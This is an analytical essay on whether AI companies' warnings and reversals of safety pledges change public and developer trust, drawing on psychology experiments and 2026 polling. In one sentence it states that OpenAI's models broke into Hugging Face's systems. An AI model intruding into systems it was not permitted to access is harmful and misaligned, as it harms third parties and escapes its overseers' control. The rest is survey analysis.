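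Hembach-Stunden and colleagues found that false alarms in the first three seasons of their experiment reduced people's response to the final warning about as much as false alarms in the last three. Unexpected disasters, however, had more influence when they were recent. The researchers conclude that people who lose trust in a warning don't regain it, and they cite an earlier study by Joslyn and LeClerc in which better forecasts later on did not make up for a bad start.

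"Don't regain it" is a strong conclusion to draw from a task that took about ten minutes. The task provides good evidence that people don't forget early false alarms within one sitting, but little evidence about whether they would still hold a warning from April against a company in December. The effect that persisted was also small.

### Apology or denial

A company accused of making a false statement or breaking a promise can admit it or deny it. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) found that the better response depends on the accusation. Participants watched a recorded interview with a job applicant accused of filing an incorrect tax return in an earlier job. Some heard that the applicant hadn't known the tax rules well enough, a failure of competence, while others heard that the applicant had done it on purpose, a failure of integrity.

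An apology repaired trust better than a denial when someone was accused of incompetence, but a denial worked better when the accusation was dishonesty. People expect even skilled workers to make occasional mistakes, so someone who admits one and promises to learn from it can still seem capable. But people tend to think that only dishonest people cheat, so an apology for cheating mostly confirms that the person is dishonest.

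This advice is uncomfortable because a guilty company could follow it too. But in the same research, denial worked better only when later evidence pointed to innocence, and apologizing worked better when it pointed to guilt. A company that expects the facts to come out therefore has a selfish reason to admit what it did.

When Anthropic apologized for Fable 5's hidden limit in June 2026, it couldn't deny the limit because its own system card described it. It presented the secrecy as poor judgment, while many critics saw it as a kind of deceit. If Kim and colleagues' results apply, the apology worked better on developers who accepted Anthropic's description than on those who didn't. Making the limit visible was probably more useful than the apology, because developers could check it.

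OpenAI took the other approach and denied that it had withdrawn GPT-6 Astra's launch post because of the benchmark scores. A true denial is a sensible answer to an accusation of dishonesty. But each applicant in the experiment gave only one answer, while OpenAI's denial came with its third explanation.

### From storms and presidents to AI companies

No experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to see an AI company keep, explain or drop a warning, and then measured whether they believed its next one. Until one does, predictions about AI companies have to rely on evidence about forecasters, presidents and job applicants, who differ from these companies in several ways.

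The most obvious difference is that an AI company sells the thing it warns about, while a weather service gains little from frightening people. When a forecast fails, people will mostly blame the weather, but when an AI company's warning comes to nothing, they can easily blame the company's self-interest. The cry-wolf effect could therefore be larger for AI companies than the 0.2 standard deviations in Hembach-Stunden and colleagues' experiment.

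LeClerc's students got up to 56 recommendations and learned each time whether frost had followed. AI companies, by contrast, have issued only a handful of prominent warnings since 2019, too few for anyone to learn a false-alarm rate from experience. Most people will rely on what others say about those warnings. If residents misjudge the record of tornado warnings even though officials keep count, they are likely to know even less about the record of AI warnings, which nobody counts. A catchy phrase such as "too dangerous to release" may then affect a company's reputation more than its record does.

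It is also much harder to tell when an AI warning has failed than when a tornado warning has. People know within hours whether a tornado appeared in the warned area, but harm from an AI model may come months later or out of sight. Eaves and colleagues note that successful precautions against natural hazards can also look like overreaction. They mention California's emergency-management system, which requires public reports after an event on what happened and what officials decided. An AI company could publish a similar report six months after restricting a model, saying whether each of its fears had come true and how many flaws defenders had since repaired.

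LeClerc's results also suggest that companies should give probabilities. When OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that it "could not rule out" that Astra was at the Critical threshold, readers could not tell whether it meant a 2% chance or a 60% chance. A number would have been more useful, and OpenAI could have revised it later without appearing to contradict itself. But weather forecasters can check their probabilities against thousands of past days, and nobody has a comparable record for AI, so a company's precise figure could be no better than a guess.

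Audiences will probably react differently. A security team can act on a company's warning without trusting the company very much. If a $1,000 precaution would prevent a break-in costing $20,000, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of that break-in is above 5%. A team that had lowered its estimate of that chance from 46% to 17% should still take the precaution. The public can do less in response and has less evidence to look at, so doubts about a company's motives are likely to matter more there. They are also likely to matter more among politicians deciding whether to act on a warning when doing so would be expensive.

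An experiment could test much of this. Participants would read a warning from an invented AI company and then learn, at random, that the company had kept the model restricted, released it without comment, released it with a description of new safeguards, or released it after an independent test of those safeguards. All of them would then read a second warning from the same company and decide how much of a real cash payment to spend on protection. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d*, measured in standard deviations, each group needs about

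*n* = 16 / *d*²

people. For an effect of 0.2, that is 400 people per group, or 1,600 in all. A fifth group of 400 could read that the company had said nothing and that an attack had followed, to see whether people forgive a false alarm more easily than a missed one.

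## How far do the public and developers trust AI companies?

About six in ten Americans have little or no confidence that US companies will develop and use AI responsibly. The share was the same in 2024, before the reversals of 2026. Many Americans have no opinion about the companies that made those reversals, so national polls are a poor way to measure the damage to trust.

### Trust in what?

Someone may trust ChatGPT to tidy up an email without trusting OpenAI, and may doubt both the company's safety claims and the government's ability to check them. Two American surveys cover all four kinds of trust. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) ran from February 17 to 23, 2026, and included 5,119 adults, with a margin of error of 1.6 points. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) presents a May 6 survey of 1,048 adults by the polling company Morning Consult.

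| Trust in | Survey | Wording | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI itself | Morning Consult | "In general, how much do you trust AI, if at all?" | 37% a lot or some, 63% a little or not at all |
| Companies | Pew | Confidence in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly" | 33% at least some, 59% not too much or none |
| Safety claims | Morning Consult | "They are upfront about the limitations and potential risks of their products" | 13% agree |
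| Government oversight | Pew | Confidence in the US government "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence (AI) effectively" | 25% at least some, 67% not too much or none |

Only 33% of respondents agreed that AI companies "dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns about AI risks", so more than half agreed with neither this statement nor the one that 13% agreed with. The 13% figure therefore doesn't mean that the other 87% think the companies are hiding something. Morning Consult also offered respondents 16 criticisms of AI companies, but none was that the companies exaggerate danger, so the survey can't show whether the public shares the critics' suspicion that "too dangerous to release" is a sales pitch.

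Americans have less confidence in the government than in the companies, but they still want someone to check the companies' work. In September, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Nearly three in four told Reuters/Ipsos that technology firms weren't doing enough to prevent harm, according to International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026).

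The wording of a question can change the result a lot, so two polls with different questions can't show a trend. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found that many people choose a middle answer when one is offered. In a recent Pew survey, 37% did so, while 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned.

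Three pollsters have each repeated a question over time. Pew found that 59% had little or no confidence in companies, the same share as in August 2024, while low confidence in the government rose from 62% to 67%. Morning Consult found that the share of Americans who don't trust AI at all rose from 27% in August 2025 to 36% in May 2026. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in a May 2025 survey of 3,007 adults. The 2023 figure was 21%, according to Gallup's *Trust in Businesses' Use of AI Improves Slightly* (2025). Gallup asked about "businesses", which include any bank or shop that uses AI, so its results are weak evidence of trust in OpenAI or Anthropic in particular.

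People outside the United States often trust AI companies much more than Americans do. Morning Consult found that ChatGPT's net trust, the share of people who trust the brand minus the share who distrust it, was 80 points in Nigeria and 73 in India, compared with 18 in the United States. It was lower still in the United Kingdom, at 11, and Canada, at 3. In YouGov polls in Britain, about three in five people weren't fans of the big AI companies (Hale, 2026, *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*).

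### Which company do people trust most?

Morning Consult asks people whether they trust each brand to do the right thing. These are the American results for March and April 2026, with the change in net trust from April 2025 to April 2026.

| Brand | A lot or some | Not much or not at all | Don't know or no opinion | Change in net trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Google) | 38% | 15% | 47% | +6 |
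| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 44% | −2.2 |
| Meta AI | 38% | 30% | 32% | −5 |
| Anthropic | 17% | 9% | 73% | +1.4 |

Among people with an opinion, 72% trusted Gemini, 65% Anthropic, 58% OpenAI and 56% Meta AI. But nearly three quarters of Americans had no opinion of Anthropic, which made several of the year's most disputed reversals. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 51% of 1,690 adults had heard of Claude and 90% had heard of ChatGPT. The survey ran on June 18 and 19, a week after Anthropic apologized for Fable 5's hidden limit.

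The table isn't quite fair to OpenAI, because Gemini and Meta AI are products while OpenAI is a company. ChatGPT's net trust of 18 points was twice OpenAI's 9 and fairly close to Gemini's 23. People may like a tool they use every day more than its maker, or they may associate the company with news about its executives and lawsuits. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) likewise reported that people trust AI's makers even less than AI.

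### What developers say

The newest large survey of developers, by the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow (2026), received 30,903 responses from 169 countries. Of the 14,304 people who answered a question about how much they trust the output of AI tools at work, 48.0% trusted it when they could easily verify it. Another 16.3% trusted it for many tasks but not for important decisions, 16.3% for low-risk tasks only, and 6.6% for many tasks including important decisions. A further 12.3% did not trust it for most tasks, and the few others were unsure or didn't use AI.

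Stack Overflow announced that 87% of developers in its 2026 survey had some trust in AI's output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". The comparison is wrong because the questions were different. In 2025 the site asked how much developers trusted the accuracy of AI output, and Stack Overflow (2025) reported that 33% trusted it and 46% distrusted it. The 87% combines four groups and includes developers who trust AI only for low-risk tasks, who might well have chosen "somewhat distrust" the year before. The 2026 figure is 23% if only developers who trust AI for many tasks are counted.

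The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* (2025) reported that the share of developers who trust AI tools fell from 43% in 2024 to 33% in 2025. However, Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) explains that the 2025 survey added a neutral option, which would have drawn some people away from the other answers. It is therefore unclear whether developers' trust has risen or fallen since 2024.

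The sample is another problem. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that people choose to take part and that Stack Overflow promotes the survey mainly to its own readers. Even 30,000 regular visitors to one website may differ from developers who never go there.

The survey also asked about output, not about the companies' honesty. Its closest comparison between companies was a question about which models developers wanted to keep using. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that slightly more chose Anthropic's than OpenAI's. The survey opened on June 23, twelve days after Anthropic's apology, so the hidden limit had evidently not driven most of Anthropic's users away. But without a similar survey from early June, it is unclear whether Anthropic's lead had shrunk.

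### Why people use tools they don't trust

YouGov (2026) found in a February poll that 63% of Americans had used AI and 58% trusted it little or not at all. These shares add up to 121%, so at least 21% of Americans have used AI without trusting it much. Similarly, in the 2025 survey of developers who use Solidity, a programming language for blockchain software, 88% used AI tools at least monthly and 45% distrusted the output.

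This is reasonable if the user can check the result. Suppose a programmer needs 60 minutes to write a piece of code by hand. An AI tool writes a version in 1 minute, checking it takes 10 minutes, and if it is wrong the programmer throws it away and starts again. If the tool is right a share *p* of the time, the average job takes

11 + 60(1 − *p*) minutes

The tool saves time if it is right more than 11/60 of the time, or about 18%. If it is wrong half the time, the average job takes 41 minutes instead of 60, so a programmer might use it all day and still tell a pollster that it can't be trusted. But if checking took 50 minutes, the tool would have to be right more than 85% of the time. Developers' habits fit this pattern. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 67% of those who developed with AI used it to generate code in familiar areas, while only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot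 live systems.

Members of the public often can't check so easily. In Pew's February survey, 42% of chatbot users had asked for medical advice. Some may have confirmed it with a doctor, and others may distrust AI in general but trust the chatbot they know. Among people who didn't use chatbots, 45% gave doubts about accuracy as a major reason, but more cited privacy (54%) or a lack of interest (60%). Use is therefore a poor measure of trust, and growth in a company's customer numbers doesn't show that customers believe what it tells them.

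### Before and after the reversals of 2026

Pew finished its survey on February 23, the day before Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Its question about companies is therefore a good baseline, but answers to the same question in a later survey would also reflect everything else that happened in between.

Morning Consult's figures for Anthropic do cover the February rewrite and the restriction of Mythos Preview in April, and they show a gain of 1.4 points over the year. Chance could explain that. If a share *t* of *n* people trust a brand and a share *d* distrust it, the standard error of net trust is

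√((*t* + *d* − (*t* − *d*)²) / *n*)

Morning Consult surveys between 700 and 5,000 people a month about each brand. With 5,000 people a month, the standard error for Anthropic is about 0.7 points, and the standard error of the difference between two months is about 1 point. With 700 a month, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.7 points. The data don't show that trust in Anthropic rose, but they make a large fall unlikely.

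Gallup (2026) surveyed Americans from June 1 to 15, a period that began before Fable 5's launch and ended after the apology. It found that 20% had high confidence in large technology companies, a group that includes many firms besides AI developers. *ChatGPT leads U.S. AI brand rankings, while Gemini shows momentum* (The Agile Brand Guide, 2026) reports YouGov's tracking of AI brands from February 1 to July 31, but the ranking measures which tool people prefer, not whether they trust the company.

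In September, OpenAI edited Astra's scores, sold a model it had rated Critical, and canceled the next one. Surprisingly, opinion of AI improved from 42% favorable and 51% unfavorable in September to 46% favorable and 45% unfavorable in early October, according to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026). A shift in either direction would not be enough to show that OpenAI's reversals caused it.

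These surveys could easily miss a real effect, because few people hear about any one reversal. Suppose one American in twenty read about Fable 5's hidden limit, and a fifth of those readers lost confidence in technology companies as a result. Even that strong reaction would lower the national figure by only 1 point. For a 1-point drop from about 20% to equal two standard errors, a pollster would need to survey about 12,800 people before the event and another 12,800 after it.

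### What else moves opinion

A fall in trust after a reversal would not by itself show that the reversal caused it. Morning Consult's average trust score for ten AI brands peaked at about 12 points in October 2025 and was down to 8.5 by April 2026. The decline began four months before Anthropic's February rewrite, so the rewrite can't have started it. Laughlin notes that the decline coincided with news of layoffs that companies attributed to AI, mental-health and privacy incidents involving chatbots, and the spread of deepfakes.

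Worry about jobs is probably part of the explanation. Gallup found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. In a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, Anthropic (2026) found that job loss was the most common fear about AI in every state. Park (2026) reports in *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* that young adults are driving a rise in concern about AI's effects on education and the environment.

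Trust also differs by political party. Among Democrats, net trust in the ten brands fell from above 12 points in October to 7.4 in April, while among Republicans it stayed near 18. Axios (2026) reported that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The Washington Times (2026) reported a gap of 1 point for Anthropic. Democrats and Republicans could read the same announcements from OpenAI, so the announcements alone don't explain why their opinions moved apart.

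Comparing countries leads to a similar conclusion. From April 2025 to April 2026, ChatGPT's net trust fell by 1.4 points in the United States and 6.5 in Australia but rose by 9.9 in India and 8.2 in Brazil. OpenAI made the same claims about its models everywhere, though people in English-speaking countries may have read more about the disputes.

Some causes are almost impossible to separate by date. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August 2026 partly because its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July. If trust had fallen in late August, the attack, the slowdown or the news coverage of both could plausibly have caused it. A loss of trust can also help cause a reversal, which is the opposite of what critics assume. Anthropic made its hidden limit visible because developers were already angry.

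Comparing one company with its rivals removes influences that affect them all, but it can still mislead. The other nine brands lost 1.7 points of net trust on average over the year, so Anthropic did about 3 points better than they did. Other news about Anthropic probably contributed to this difference, or it is partly chance, so it isn't good evidence that dropping a safety pledge helps a company's reputation. A reversal by one company may also lower trust in its rivals, especially among people who can't tell the companies apart, so the comparison could hide some of the damage.

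### A survey that could isolate the effect

A better survey would ask the same people the same questions every month about AI, several named companies, those companies' safety claims and government oversight. Surveying the same people makes small changes easier to detect because most of the differences between individuals cancel out. If the correlation between a person's answers in two months is *r*, the survey needs 1 − *r* times as many people as each of two separate samples would. With a correlation of 0.7, about 3,800 people questioned twice could replace two samples of 12,800.

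This still wouldn't separate the effect of a reversal from the effect of other news in the same month. To do that, the researchers could show a random half of the panel a short, neutral account of a real reversal soon after it happened, and show the other half an unrelated item about the same company. Both halves would have lived through the same other events, so any difference in trust beyond chance would come from reading about the reversal.

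The account would have to be fair, since "broke its promise" and "updated its policy" would produce different results. The company and one of its critics could both approve the text. The researchers should ask about trust before asking what people had already heard, to avoid reminding them of the controversy. They should also repeat the trust questions a month later, because an effect that disappears within weeks matters much less. The results would show how people react when they learn of a reversal. To estimate the reversal's effect on national opinion, the researchers would also need to know how many people had learned of it outside the study.

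### What online protests can show

Posts on X, Reddit and Hacker News are good evidence of what some users objected to and how quickly. No national poll would have detected the objections to Fable 5's hidden limit in June, or reached Anthropic in time to influence its decision.

Angry posts online don't show how many people agreed with them. Annoyed customers are more likely to post than satisfied ones, one person can post many times, and websites tend to promote whatever gets the most replies. If 1% of a million customers are furious and half of those write a post, that makes 5,000 angry posts, enough to fill anyone's feed even if no other customers post.

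A small group may still be right, and may include the people who know most about the problem. Developers who build on Claude were better placed to judge the hidden limit than the half of Americans who had never heard of Claude. Their posts are most useful when they include evidence others can check, such as a log or a passage from a system card.
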